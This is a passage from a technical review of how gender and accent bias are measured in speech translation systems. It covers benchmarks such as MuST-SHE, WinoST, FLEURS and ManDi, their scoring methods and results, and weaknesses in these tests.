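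So the systems get the grammar right but the gender wrong. They also sometimes use both genders for the same speaker. Gaido and colleagues give an example in which a woman describes herself as "a researcher, a professor", and two of their systems wrote the feminine "chercheuse" followed by the masculine "professeur". The grammar doesn't require the two nouns to match.

Because of agreement chains, the number of independent decisions in MuST-SHE is also well below the number of annotated words. If a system makes one choice for a phrase of four marked words, the scoring counts four successes or four failures. Small differences between systems therefore deserve less confidence than the word counts suggest. Repeated speakers reduce the effective sample size too. Fucci and colleagues used 551 Italian segments from Category 1, which came from only 147 speakers.

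### A small German test

German was the first target language outside the Romance family. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2023) built a text-only version of 200 segments from TED material in *Test Suites Task*. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2024) added the audio in *FBK@IWSLT Test Suites Task*. They took it from videos of the talks and used software to match it to the transcripts. Such software gets about 90% of the matches right, so two students checked every segment and corrected the errors.

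Only 46 of the 200 segments are in category 1, half of them feminine and half masculine, because German rarely marks the speaker's gender. An Italian woman says "sono andata" for "I went" and a man says "sono andato", but the German "ich bin gegangen" is the same for both. German adjectives after "I am" don't change either. The gender-marked words are therefore mostly nouns, such as "Aktivistin" or "Aktivist" for "activist". If nouns are as difficult in German as in the Romance languages, feminine forms in the German test should be unusually hard to translate correctly.

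Four teams submitted 13 systems to the 2024 evaluation, and all of them were cascades, which transcribe speech and then translate the transcript. The results therefore provide no evidence about whether any system can use the speaker's voice when translating, even though the test used recorded speech.

In Category 2 the systems did well for both genders, with accuracies of 85–88% for feminine words and 79–83% for masculine words. On words about the speaker, every system did better on the masculine, with accuracies of 65–87%, compared with 39–68% for the feminine. The paper concludes that all systems choose masculine forms "almost by default", which seems too strong, since six of the 13 got at least half of the feminine words right.

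The sample is too small to rank the systems. The whole test has only 35 feminine words that refer to speakers, and no system produced all of them in a scorable form. The best score, 68.18%, works out to 15 correct words out of 22, and the worst, 39.13%, to 9 out of 23.

It is also unclear how a cascade could reach 68% without access to the voice. Eleven text translators were tested on the same German sentences in 2023, and their feminine accuracy on words about the speaker ranged from 11% to 50%. Most of the speech teams split the recordings themselves, so their translators may have had neighbouring words that revealed the speaker's gender. With so few words, chance could also explain part of the difference.

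### Whose speech it is

TED talks are rehearsed monologues, mostly by people presenting professional work. They have few interruptions or half-finished sentences and little background noise, unlike phone calls or doctor's visits, where wrong gender forms might do more harm. The occupations in the test are common in talks by experts and may be rarer elsewhere.

The speakers don't represent the general public either. *Study finds increase in women giving TED talks but not ethnic minorities*, a press release from the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, reports that women's share of the talks rose from under a third in 2006 to more than half in early 2017, while members of ethnic minorities gave about one talk in five over the same period. Balancing men and women, as MuST-SHE does, doesn't correct for the ethnic imbalance. A system that works well for the women in the test could still work badly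 for women whose accents are rare in TED talks.

The full test covers only translation from English into Spanish, French and Italian. These languages mark gender in similar ways, so they are easy to compare, but readers can infer little from the results about translation into Arabic, Hindi or Polish. Conti and colleagues call for work on more varied languages, including source languages without gender.

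The labels are also binary. Gaido and colleagues found a few talks by TED speakers who use "they", but the human translations had no gender-neutral forms for them, and the team left these talks out of its training data. Transgender speakers, children and people with vocal impairments are almost absent from MuST-C. The test therefore can't show how a system treats the people whose voices are the least reliable guide to their gender.

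The labels record the English pronouns a speaker accepts, from which FBK infers the forms the speaker most likely wants in translation. FBK states that pronouns don't map directly onto identity and that it assumes nothing about identity. Later papers sometimes read more into the labels than FBK intended. Conti and colleagues, for example, describe them as reflecting speakers' "self-identified gender".

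### The words that escape scoring

Coverage is often not much above half. In the 2022 study it ranged from 53% to 72%, and for verbs alone it fell as low as 32%. Gender accuracy describes only the words that match the reference, and a system might behave quite differently on the rest.

Several teams have checked the unscored words by reading them. Gaido and colleagues examined 100 segments and found that only about a third of the unscored cases were bad translations. In the rest, the system had conveyed the meaning in different words. In the 2022 study, Savoldi and colleagues read more than 5,000 unscored words from the two smaller systems. The letter-by-letter system did better on gender, as it had in the automatic scores.

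Fucci and colleagues give the clearest figures. One of them read the unscored Italian output of three newer systems and judged the gender where possible. For instance, a system might have written "stupito" where the reference had "stupefatto"; both are masculine and mean "amazed". Adding these cases raised coverage from 55–65% to 70–78%. Accuracy changed by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points, far too little to alter the order of the systems. This is a good answer to the objection, at least for Italian, although it rests on one person's judgement.

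MuST-SHE gives no credit for translations that avoid gender. For "I felt really good", one French reference has "je me suis senti vraiment bien", in which "senti" is masculine. A system in the 2022 study produced "je me sentais vraiment bien", which is correct for a speaker of any gender. MuST-SHE counts "senti" as not covered, as it would if the word had been mistranslated. A system that sensibly avoided gender when the gender was unclear would therefore get lower coverage and no gain in accuracy. Savoldi and colleagues found a considerable number of such rewordings, mostly involving verbs, and recommend tests that recognise them as a third option.

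Some of the scored words are doubtful too, because the scoring program looks for matching words and an article like "la" can appear anywhere in an Italian sentence. The matched "la" may go with the word for "table" or "city" instead of one that refers to the speaker. Conti and colleagues therefore left articles out, which reduced their data to between 309 and 453 words per language, depending on the system.

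### Overlap with the training data

MuST-SHE is drawn from MuST-C, which is also a popular training set. If a system is trained on all of MuST-C, its training data may include the test sentences and their correct translations. Memorizing them would raise its scores for both genders and make it look less biased than it would be with a new speaker.

Bentivogli and colleagues removed the MuST-SHE segments from their MuST-C training data. The test also has a column that shows which part of MuST-C each segment came from, so other researchers can do the same. But removing single segments may not be enough, because other sentences from the same talk can stay in the training data, and a system could still learn from the same woman's voice paired with feminine forms.

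Overlap between training and test data is harder to check in ready-made models. Fucci and colleagues used different speakers to train and test their gender classifiers, but two of the three translation models they studied had already been trained on MuST-C, and the paper does not report whether that training included MuST-SHE segments. Outsiders can't check this for many recent systems because developers seldom release the training data, as Conti and colleagues point out. TED talks have been online with translations for years, so a newer system may have been trained on them even if its developers never used MuST-C.

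## Text bias tests read aloud

Researchers can turn a text test into a speech test by having someone read the sentences aloud. Costa-jussà and colleagues made WinoST by having one American woman record WinoMT's 3,888 sentences. They then equalised and filtered the audio, so the test is clean narration without the noise of a phone call. WinoST applies WinoMT's scoring to the text a system produces from each recording.

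One of the recorded sentences is "The construction worker asked the nurse for an examination because she was injured." In its Spanish translation, a system in the original study used the masculine "el trabajador" for the construction worker, the feminine "la enfermera" for the nurse, and the feminine "herida" for "injured". WinoST counts this translation as wrong because the construction worker is a woman. The mistake also changes the meaning, because the nurse is now the one who is injured.

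### The first results

Costa-jussà's team trained a direct system for each of four target languages on TED talks from MuST-C. The table compares the systems' WinoST scores with the best accuracy Stanovsky and colleagues found in 2019 among commercial text translators on the written sentences. As in WinoMT, a high ΔG indicates a bias towards masculine forms, and a high ΔS indicates a bias towards stereotypes.

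| Target language | Speech accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS | Best text accuracy, 2019 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 51.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 74.1 |
| Spanish | 45.2 | 25.7 | 12.3 | 59.4 |
| French | 43.2 | 13.7 | 14.5 | 63.6 |
| Italian | 37.3 | 23.6 | 5.6 | 42.4 |

(The paper's discussion gives the Spanish ΔS as 25.7, which is the ΔG in its own table.)

The text translators did better in every language, but this doesn't show that speech adds bias. Costa-jussà and colleagues note that their speech system also translated less well in general. The accuracy figures also suggest poor translation. About 47% of the scored people in WinoMT are men, so a system that used a recognisable masculine form for everybody would score about 47%. The Spanish, French and Italian systems all scored less than that, which a masculine default can't explain. They must often have dropped or mistranslated the occupation,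 or used a word that the scoring programs couldn't classify.

The German system's accuracy was only 51%. Both of its differences are close to zero, which makes it look the fairest, but a system that chose genders at random would have similar scores.

The team also read some of the translations and reported that "nurse" was always feminine in Spanish and Italian, and "developer" always masculine in Italian and French. One of the paper's own Spanish examples has "el enfermero", a male nurse, so "always" is a little too strong. The results are now dated, as the systems were small even for 2020.

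### Twelve cascades, three language models

The best modern evidence from WinoST comes from Hearing to Translate, a 2025 benchmark suite by Papi and colleagues. It covers 13 language pairs and nine conditions, including background noise, stuttering, accents and long talks. It tests 22 systems: 12 cascades, six SpeechLLMs and four speech models that can translate directly. All ran with standard settings except one SpeechLLM, whose output was unusable with those settings.

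The cascades are useful for locating bias because each of the four speech models (Whisper, Seamless, Canary and OWSM) supplied transcripts to each of three language models (Aya, Gemma3 and Tower+). A reader can therefore compare the scores of two cascades that differ in only one model.

For WinoST, the team applies its relative gap formula to F1 scores, subtracting the feminine score from the masculine score and expressing the difference as a percentage of the masculine score. The table gives averages for translation from English into German, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. Whisper has no score of its own because it translates only into English.

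| Speech model | Translating alone | Transcribing for Aya | Transcribing for Gemma3 | Transcribing for Tower+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | – | 17.8 | 26.1 | −3.9 |
| Seamless | 30.9 | 19.0 | 26.5 | −3.1 |
| Canary | 8.6 | 17.7 | 25.7 | −4.0 |
| OWSM | 51.6 | 18.9 | 25.2 | −4.2 |

Changing the language model from Gemma3 to Tower+ moves the gap by about 30 points, while changing the transcriber moves it by 1.3 at most. OWSM, for example, had a gap of 51.6 when it translated on its own, but a system that used it to transcribe for Tower+ did slightly better on feminine forms.

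General translation quality can't explain the difference between the language models. With Whisper as the transcriber, Gemma3 scored 92.9 and Tower+ 93.2 for translation out of English on FLEURS.

Papi and colleagues conclude that gender bias comes mainly from the component that generates the text. For cascades on this test, they are clearly right, though the test makes that result likely. The words of each sentence indicate the gender, so the transcriber only has to write down "she" or "he", which is easy with a clean studio recording. Running WinoST on a cascade is therefore almost the same as running WinoMT on its language model. The result doesn't show what a system does when only the voice indicates gender.

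The Tower+ result also calls for caution, because an average near zero can combine a masculine lean in one language with a feminine lean in another. WinoMT has also been public since 2019, so any recent language model may have seen its sentences in training. Still, the Tower+ cascades also had almost no stereotype gap, which makes it less likely that averaging explains their good result. They are an exception to the paper's conclusion that all three kinds of system often default to masculine forms.

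### SpeechLLMs vary much more

The gaps for the six SpeechLLMs range from 8.6 to 65.8. The table also shows each model's FLEURS score for general translation quality out of English, where higher is better.

| SpeechLLM | WinoST gap | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Voxtral | 8.6 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 12.2 | 94.4 |
| DeSTA2 | 14.0 | 78.3 |
| Spire | 14.5 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 48.1 | 82.2 |
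| Phi-4-Multimodal | 65.8 | 71.0 |

Translation quality seems to matter, but it doesn't fully explain the gaps. The two models that translate best have the smallest gaps, and the worst has the largest. But Spire and Qwen2-Audio translate about equally well, and Qwen2-Audio's gap is more than three times as large as Spire's. DeSTA2 translates worse than either and has a small gap.

These models differ in their speech encoders, language models and training data, so nobody can tell from the scores which of these is responsible. A fairer comparison would pair a SpeechLLM with a cascade that uses the same language model. Papi and colleagues did this for Qwen3-Omni, but compared only general translation quality.

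Systems with larger WinoST gaps tended to do worse on anti-stereotypical sentences, with a moderate correlation of 0.54. This correlation rests on fewer independent cases than the number of systems suggests, because four cascades with the same language model behave almost identically.

### Relative and absolute gaps

The 2020 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable. The Spanish system from 2020 and the cascade of Canary and Gemma3 both have a published figure of 25.7, but the Spanish figure is a difference in points and the other is a percentage of the masculine score.

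Suppose a system has an F1 score of 80 for masculine forms and 60 for feminine forms. The original ΔG is 80 − 60 = 20, and the relative gap is 100 × 20 / 80 = 25. A weaker system that scores 40 and 20 also has a ΔG of 20, but its relative gap is 50.

The relative measure therefore makes weak systems look more biased than ΔG does. This may be reasonable, since the weaker system's quality for women is only half its quality for men. But Phi-4-Multimodal's 65.8 can't be compared with an old ΔG without the underlying F1 scores. Its ΔG would be 46 points if its masculine F1 were 70, but 33 if it were 50.

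The stereotype scores have the same problem. Papi and colleagues express the difference between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical accuracy as a percentage of the stereotypical accuracy, whereas the original WinoST paper reports the difference itself.

### Adding speech to a language model

*Listen and Speak Fairly* (2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of speech. It tests four SpeechLLMs on a subset of the WinoST recordings and compares each with a cascade that pairs Whisper with the text model the SpeechLLM was built from. The scores use the original absolute ΔG. The table shows averages across German, Spanish, French and Italian, rounded to whole numbers, with the cascade first and the SpeechLLM second.

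| Text model → SpeechLLM | Accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Qwen-Audio | 63 → 58 | 17 → 24 | 12 → 7 |
| Vicuna 7B → SALMONN 7B | 65 → 53 | 10 → 36 | 9 → 4 |
| Vicuna 13B → SALMONN 13B | 60 → 55 | 15 → 29 | 13 → 9 |
| Llama 2 7B → WavLLM | 57 → 53 | 21 → 31 | 10 → 7 |

Every SpeechLLM was less accurate than its cascade and favoured masculine forms more, in all four languages. The difference between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences shrank in 15 of the 16 comparisons. (WavLLM in German is the exception.)

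The paper interprets the smaller ΔS as less reliance on stereotypes. A stronger masculine default would produce the same numbers, as it probably did in SYSTRAN's Arabic translations in 2019. The large increases in ΔG make this explanation at least as plausible as the paper's.

It is also unclear whether the audio or the extra training caused the decline. Training a language model to accept speech changes the model, and the paper suggests that the speech data contained more masculine words. Giving each SpeechLLM the same sentences as written text would help to separate the two causes. The training would be the likely cause if the translations were just as masculine, but if the masculine lean disappeared, the problem would be in how the model handles audio.

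The best system in the study, a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o, reached 81% accuracy in German (ΔG 3.5) and 65.5% in Italian (ΔG 10.3). As with Tower+, the cascade did well because its text model did.

The study also tested spoken output from SeamlessM4T v2, a direct system from Meta that can produce text or speech. The researchers transcribed the spoken translations with Whisper before scoring them. Accuracy differed by little more than one percentage point between text and speech in each language. This method needs care in French, where many masculine and feminine forms sound the same. For example, "employé" and "employée" are pronounced alike, so the test may end up scoring the spelling Whisper produces.

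### HolisticBias in a synthetic voice

*Listen and Speak Fairly* used six synthetic voices for tasks such as continuing a sentence, but kept the human recordings for translation. Meta used synthetic speech to test translation in *SeamlessM4T* (2023), which evaluated the first version of its system.

The researchers used text-to-speech software to read aloud the sentences of Multilingual HolisticBias, which average six words, in 19 languages. The software couldn't read digits reliably, so they first rewrote numbers as words, turning "50 years old" into "fifty years old". Its output also varied from one run to the next, so they repeated the measurements three times and averaged the results.

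For translation out of English, the test compares each output with a masculine and a feminine reference. The Spanish references for "I'm a homemaker" are "Soy amo de casa" and "Soy ama de casa". Outputs are scored with chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters the output shares with the reference. SeamlessM4T averaged 49.9 against the masculine references and 45.0 against the feminine ones, a relative difference of 10.9%. A cascade of Whisper and Meta's text translator NLLB had almost the same difference, 11.2%.

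The paper describes its result as a preference of about 10% for the masculine, but a gap of 10% could reflect a very strong preference. The two Spanish references differ by a single letter, so a system that always wrote "amo" would still share most of its characters with the feminine version. The result therefore doesn't mean that the system chose masculine forms 55% of the time and feminine forms 45%. Researchers could find the largest possible gap by scoring the masculine references against the feminine ones.

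For translation into English, the researchers synthesised speech from the masculine and feminine versions of each sentence and compared the quality of the translations. The English scored 54.3 when the source was masculine and 52.4 when it was feminine. The speech software may have affected the result. In Arabic, the feminine sentences scored higher, the reverse of what earlier researchers had found with text. The researchers suggest that the language code used for the speech software caused this.

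The team also scored spoken translations, both by transcribing them and computing chrF and by using BLASER 2.0, an automatic measure that can compare speech directly. The masculine advantage when translating out of English was 10.6% with transcription and only 0.6% with BLASER. A likely reason is that BLASER is insensitive to a changed word ending. The team suggests that the transcriber may have added bias, but this is less likely because the system's written translations, which needed no transcriber, had a gap of 10.9%.

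The Seamless Communication Team used the test again in *Joint speech and text machine translation for up to 100 languages* (2025). Version 2 of the system handled masculine and feminine source sentences slightly more evenly, by 0.4 percentage points for written translations. When it translated out of English, its bias towards masculine forms grew by 0.2 points. The team concludes that better translation alone doesn't seem to remove the masculine default.

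That conclusion may be correct, but version 2 is a weak test of it because its general translation quality out of English had barely improved, with BLEU rising from 21.8 to 22.2. The comparison of Gemma3 and Tower+ is stronger evidence, because their translations were almost equally good but their gaps differed by 30 points.

### What reading aloud changes

Some problems with these tests come from the original sentences. Others arise only when somebody turns the sentences into sound.

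WinoST's only speaker is a woman. A direct system might respond to her voice by using more feminine forms for the people she describes. If so, WinoST would underestimate how strongly that system favours masculine forms when a man is speaking. A researcher could check by recording the same sentences in several male and female voices and comparing each system's scores across them. Cascades would be a good baseline, since only recognition errors could make their scores change with the voice.

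If the extra voices are synthetic, they need checking first, because speech software can read expressively and might make the same voice sound more feminine when the topic is childcare. Liu and colleagues tested for this before their experiment on voice and stereotype. They ran two gender classifiers on 60 recordings in each of three languages, and neither misclassified any. They also checked that pitch did not shift with the topic.

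Even a good synthetic voice can change what a test measures. The written sentence "I'm a homemaker" doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, but a voice reading it aloud may sound male or female. The *SeamlessM4T* evaluation treats its spoken English sentences as ambiguous. If the voice sounded male, a direct system could reasonably choose masculine translations, but the test would count them as evidence of bias. Using both a male and a female voice would show whether the system was following the speaker's voice or defaulting to the masculine.

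Sentences read aloud also differ from conversation. People hesitate, repeat themselves and talk over noise, and they rarely describe a dispute between a developer and a designer in a single sentence. The clean recordings probably help explain why the choice of transcriber mattered so little in Hearing to Translate. Papi and colleagues found that on noisy recordings from another benchmark, transcribers often invented text, which the language models then translated. Adding noise or hesitations to the WinoST recordings would test the effect of sound without changing the words.

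Testing the effect of the wording requires new sentences, and one way to get them is to let people speak freely. For *Seamless* (2023), Meta asked employees who spoke English and another language to try to make SeamlessM4T v2 fail. They produced 438 usable attempts, and 93 of the written translations contained a critical error, including 13 with a wrong gender. The participants were looking for errors and had suggestions such as "My boss is very fair to her employees", so the numbers don't show how often mistakes happen in ordinary use. But a similar exercise in which people described a fixed set of situations in their own words could show whether WinoST's results depend on its phrasing.

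### Errors that look like bias

A system can fail WinoST because of a speech recognition error. If it transcribes "she" as "he", even a perfect translation of the transcript will give the developer in the sentence the wrong gender.

Costa-jussà and colleagues investigated this by running the recordings through a speech recogniser. It was poor by current standards, getting about one word in four wrong on TED talks. Yet it got 98.72% of the pronouns right once they set aside misspelled occupations. It did much worse on occupations, misspelling 680, or about one for every six recordings. The pronoun figure doesn't distinguish "she" heard as "he" from the reverse, and these errors would create a gender gap only if one kind were more common than the other.

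*WinoST* (2020) describes a download that includes the written sentences along with the audio, which makes a more direct check possible. A researcher can give a cascade's translator the correct text, then the recogniser's transcript, and attribute any change in the score to recognition. The same comparison works for the many direct systems and SpeechLLMs that accept text as well as audio, but it can't separate mishearing from the influence of the speaker's voice. Repeating the comparison in several voices would help to separate the two.

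Poor translation has a similar effect, because WinoMT's accuracy score doesn't distinguish a wrong gender from a missing occupation. Studies that use MuST-SHE report both coverage and gender accuracy, and doing the same for WinoMT's occupation words would separate the two errors.

Researchers can also compare systems of equal quality, such as the Gemma3 and Tower+ cascades. SpeechLLMs vary widely in quality, so reporting coverage would be more practical for them.

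### Artificial and natural tests together

Costa-jussà and colleagues argue that WinoST complements MuST-SHE rather than replacing it. WinoST offers more control than any collection of talks, while MuST-SHE has real speakers and sentences in which only the voice indicates gender.

There is a good case for using WinoST and MuST-SHE together, because each can help explain the other's results. If a system does well on WinoST but uses masculine forms for women speakers in MuST-SHE's first-person sentences, it can probably choose gendered forms based on a pronoun but not on the speaker's voice. If it does badly on both, it may have a more general problem producing gendered words.

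The WinoST team also proposes a test between the two, which would combine natural voices with a clear answer. Researchers would search transcripts of real speech for sentences built like those in WinoMT, as others had already done with written text, and keep the matching audio from many speakers. The test would probably be small, since people seldom mention two occupations and then use a pronoun that can refer to only one of them.

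## Comparing translation quality between groups of speakers

MuST-SHE and WinoST score a few chosen words in each sentence. The other method compares the quality of whole translations between groups of speakers.

Papi and colleagues applied the method to FLEURS, in which people read prepared sentences aloud. They calculated the gap by subtracting women's average quality score from men's and expressing the difference as a percentage of the men's score, so a negative gap means women got better translations.

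As with the relative gap for WinoST, the same difference in points gives a larger percentage gap for a weaker system. A two-point difference is about 2% when translations of men's speech score 90, but 4% when they score 50.

### Results for men and women

The team scored every translation with two quality estimation tools, xCOMET and MetricX. The table gives the gaps for some of the systems.

| System | From English, xCOMET | From English, MetricX | Into English, xCOMET | Into English, MetricX |
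|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWSM | 8.5 | −7.1 | 9.6 | 2.2 |
| OWSM + Aya | −2.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Seamless | −1.3 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Seamless + Tower+ | −2.4 | −1.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | −2.3 | −1.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Voxtral | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

Every system except OWSM had an xCOMET gap between −2.4 and 0.9. The gap for Google's commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was −1.8 when translating from English and −0.6 when translating into English.

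These differences are small. The largest, −2.4%, is about two xCOMET points, and most of the others are smaller. Papi and colleagues cite research suggesting that when two systems differ by two points on xCOMET, human judges agree with the metric's ranking about 90% of the time.

When translating from English, 18 of the 20 systems did slightly better for women. But all 20 translated the same English recordings, so nearly every system would do better for women if the women in FLEURS happened to have clearer recordings or easier sentences.

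On xCOMET, OWSM favoured men by 8.5% from English and 9.6% into English. It was also the weakest translator in the comparison, with an average score of about 52 from English, so the 8.5% gap is between four and five points. Two other results cast doubt on whether OWSM has particular trouble with women's voices. When it only transcribed and a language model translated, the gaps from English ranged from 0.3 to −2.1. If OWSM misrecognised women's speech much more often than men's, those cascades should have had the same problem. Also, on MetricX, OWSM's gap from English was −7.1, in favour of women, so the direction of that gap depends on the scoring tool. Into English, the gap favoured men on both tools, though it was only 2.2% on MetricX.

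### Why misgendering hardly shows

On FLEURS, Phi-4-Multimodal translated women's speech from English slightly better than men's, yet on WinoST it leaned more strongly masculine than any other system, with a gap of 65.8%. The two results are compatible because FLEURS speakers read prepared sentences, which are seldom about themselves, so a system has few chances to misgender them. It has even fewer when translating into English, because English adjectives and participles have no gender.

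Even when a sentence gives the system a chance to make a gender error, the error affects only one or two words, and averaging over all sentences makes its effect on the score smaller still. In an invented example, a system translates 1,000 sentences spoken by men and 1,000 spoken by women, and both groups would average 90 if there were no gender errors. Fifty of the women's sentences contain a word that describes the speaker, and the system makes every one of those words masculine. If the scoring tool detects each error and deducts 10 points from that sentence, the women's average falls to 89.5, a gap of 0.6%. The system has misgendered the speaker in all fifty sentences, but its gap is smaller than most of the gaps in the table for translation from English.

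The example also overstates what the scoring tool can detect. A tool that reads only the transcript and the translation usually can't detect that the speaker is a woman, so it has no basis for deducting points.

### Comparison with transcription

In *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) used a similar method to study transcription. They ran Whisper and SeamlessM4T on recordings of people reading sentences aloud in 19 languages (FLEURS and Common Voice) and of European Parliament speeches in 11 languages (VoxPopuli).

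For most languages the team measured the word error rate, which compares the number of wrong, missing and added words with the length of the correct transcript. The formula is therefore turned round:

Gap = 100 × (female error rate − male error rate) / male error rate

A positive number still means that men get better results, because a higher error rate is worse.

Which group was transcribed better depended on the language, model and dataset. On average, both models transcribed women better in FLEURS and VoxPopuli, which is consistent with the slight advantage for women in translation from English. But the gaps in transcription were much wider than those in translation. SeamlessM4T's gaps on FLEURS ranged from about −10% to 11%, and the gaps on Common Voice were larger.

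Part of the contrast comes from how the gap is calculated. If a system scores 93 out of 100 for men and 92 for women, the score for women is 1.1% lower, but their shortfall from a perfect score is 14% larger (8 points against 7). Quality scores don't convert neatly into error rates, but a gap of 1% or 2% is less reassuring than it seems when a system already scores near the top of the scale.

Averaging across languages can also hide gaps. The figures for translation into English combine speakers of up to six languages. If translations are better for men in the German recordings and for women in the Spanish ones, the average gap may be close to zero even though both languages have one. This may explain why Papi and colleagues found slightly smaller gaps for translation into English than from it. The average for translation from English covers several target languages but the same English speakers,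 so differences between groups of speakers are less likely to cancel out.

To measure something closer to what users experience, Attanasio and colleagues suggest choosing the highest acceptable error rate and counting how many of each group's recordings exceed it. In the Arabic part of FLEURS, Whisper's word error rate was above 20% for about 40% of women's recordings and half of men's. At a limit of about 40%, the shares for the two groups were equal. In Dutch, they were already equal at 20%. Translation researchers could similarly report the share of men's and women's recordings whose translations fall below a minimum quality score.

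### Other causes of a gap

A difference in translation quality between two groups of recordings may have causes other than the speakers' gender, most obviously that the groups read different sentences. Attanasio and colleagues counted parts of speech and names in the transcripts and found that, in several languages, men's and women's recordings differed in these respects even when people were reading aloud.

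The team then checked whether such differences explained the errors. The features of the wording accounted for about 9% of the variation in error rates on average, and pitch, loudness and speaking rate together for about 3%, so neither explains much of the transcription gaps. Wording may matter more in translation, since an idiom or a long sentence can be easy to transcribe but hard to translate.

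The small number of speakers is a more serious problem. FLEURS doesn't identify individual speakers, so the team used voice-comparison software to group the recordings. They found 13 men and 15 or 16 women for English (the paper gives both figures), and four of each for German. With so few speakers, one man with a poor microphone could noticeably lower the German men's average. These counts probably cover the whole collection, so a study that uses only the test recordings may have even fewer voices.

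More recordings from the same people don't solve this. Attanasio and colleagues drew 1,000 balanced samples of recordings for each comparison and tested whether the average error rates differed. Drawing more samples makes such a test more sensitive but adds no speakers, so a statistically significant gap in their results may not hold for a new group of men and women.

Faulty recordings can also produce a gap. The team noticed that some Spanish clips in FLEURS contained only background noise, most of them labelled as women's, and removed all of these clips before calculating error rates. Keeping them in a translation study would lower women's scores.

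Finally, researchers disagree about what the labels mean. Papi and colleagues describe FLEURS as balanced by speakers' sex, while Attanasio and colleagues treat the same labels as the gender that speakers declared. The distinction matters most for transgender speakers. Researchers need to know speakers' gender to test whether women get worse translations, and they need pitch measurements to test whether systems translate high voices less accurately.

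Common Voice also lets people choose "Other" as their gender. Attanasio and colleagues compared these speakers with men in five languages, using between 8 and 86 recordings per language. In English, SeamlessM4T's error rate was 39% higher for speakers who chose "Other", while Whisper's was the same for both groups. In Catalan, which had only eight recordings, the gaps were 53% for SeamlessM4T and 5% for Whisper. The team treats these results as exploratory. They show that the two models can perform very differently on the same recordings, but not how well either would perform for non-binary speakers in general.

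### Accents and dialects

ManDi, a collection of Mandarin recordings, avoids several of these problems. Its 36 speakers read the same texts twice, once in Standard Mandarin and once in their own regional dialect, so a gap between the two readings can't come from different people or different texts. Papi and colleagues had 17 systems translate the poems and short passages into English. They calculated the gap with Standard Mandarin in place of the male score, so a positive number means that Standard Mandarin got better translations.

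| System | Gap, xCOMET | Gap, MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 4.6 | 32.5 |
| OWSM | 1.8 | 31.6 |
| Seamless | 31.1 | 37.0 |
| Whisper + Aya | 38.9 | 18.6 |
| OWSM + Tower+ | 49.2 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 14.2 | 1.9 |
| Voxtral | 17.8 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 20.2 | −9.2 |

Many of these gaps are more than ten times as large as the typical gender gap on FLEURS. Papi and colleagues suggest two reasons: training data probably contain far more Standard Mandarin, and words sound different in the dialects. The Taiyuan dialect, which got the worst translations, has merged tones that are distinct in Standard Mandarin. Since tone distinguishes Mandarin words, a speech recogniser may transcribe the wrong word. In a cascade, the translation model then can't check that word against the recording.

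The two scoring tools give very different results for individual systems. Whisper's gap is 4.6% on one and 32.5% on the other, and Qwen3-Omni does better on the standard variety with one tool but better on the dialects with the other. Papi and colleagues conclude from the xCOMET results that Whisper and OWSM are less biased towards Standard Mandarin than the cascades are, but the MetricX results don't support this. OWSM's small xCOMET gap may also reflect poor translations of both varieties, since a system that does badly on Standard Mandarin has little room to do worse on a dialect.

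The general finding is better supported. Twelve of the 17 systems had a gap of at least 10% on both tools, so people who speak these dialects probably get considerably worse translations from most of the systems.

For accents in other languages, the team used CommonAccent, which contains up to 100 Common Voice recordings of each variety. It covers English, German, Spanish and Italian, with 4 to 16 varieties of each. No variety counts as the standard, so the team compared average quality and how much it varied between accents. South Asian English, Austrian German and Río de la Plata Spanish were among the hardest to translate. Quality varied most in the SpeechLLMs DeSTA2, Phi-4-Multimodal and Spire.

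Systems that used Seamless did best on CommonAccent. With Aya translating from English, the Seamless cascade scored 91.7 and the Whisper cascade 86.6. Papi and colleagues conclude that a system's ability to handle accents depends mainly on its speech encoder. Seamless may instead be good at Common Voice recordings, the source of both CommonAccent and the general benchmark CoVoST2. It had a similar lead on CoVoST2, 88.9 to 84.5. On FLEURS the two cascades tied at 93.2.

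### Other traits

The gap formula works for any trait labeled in a collection of recordings, such as age or race, and it doesn't depend on the target language's grammar. The Mandarin results are a good reason to use it more widely, because a developer who compared only men with women might see gaps of 1% or 2% and miss a much larger one between dialects.

However, ManDi's design is hard to copy for most traits. One person can read a text in two dialects but can't change their age or race between readings. For these traits, researchers would need many people in each group to read the same sentences under similar recording conditions.

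They would also have to choose a baseline. Dividing by one group's score treats that group as the norm, which is easy to justify for Standard Mandarin but not for one accent of English. Reporting how far scores vary across all groups, as the team did for CommonAccent, removes the need for a baseline.

Traits also combine, so a small average gap between men and women could hide poor results for women with a particular accent. Attanasio and colleagues note that dialect and sexual orientation, like gender, affect the voice, and ask the makers of speech collections to record more such traits. Combining traits divides speakers into smaller groups, so collections like FLEURS, with a handful of voices in some languages, are much too small for these comparisons.

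### Testing the scoring tools

All these comparisons depend on automatic scores. Papi and colleagues checked theirs against human ratings of three systems, with 60 items for each of eight language pairs. Across all the ratings, the average correlation was 0.46 for xCOMET and 0.57 for MetricX. For ranking the three translations of a single sentence, the correlations fell to about 0.15 and 0.13, respectively. The tools are therefore more useful for comparing systems over many sentences than for detecting small differences within a single sentence, such as a wrongly gendered ending.

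*Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* tests directly whether scoring tools respond to gender, using 1,612 contrastive pairs from MuST-SHE. A tool gets a point when it rates the correct translation above the gender-swapped one, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Tool | Source input | Spanish (%) | French (%) | Italian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi | Transcript | 61.5 | 60.6 | 55.2 |
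| COMET-Partial | Transcript | 52.4 | 55.7 | 51.8 |
| BLASER 2.0 | Audio | 52.0 | 51.6 | 51.7 |
| SpeechQE | Audio | 37.0 | 36.0 | 31.0 |
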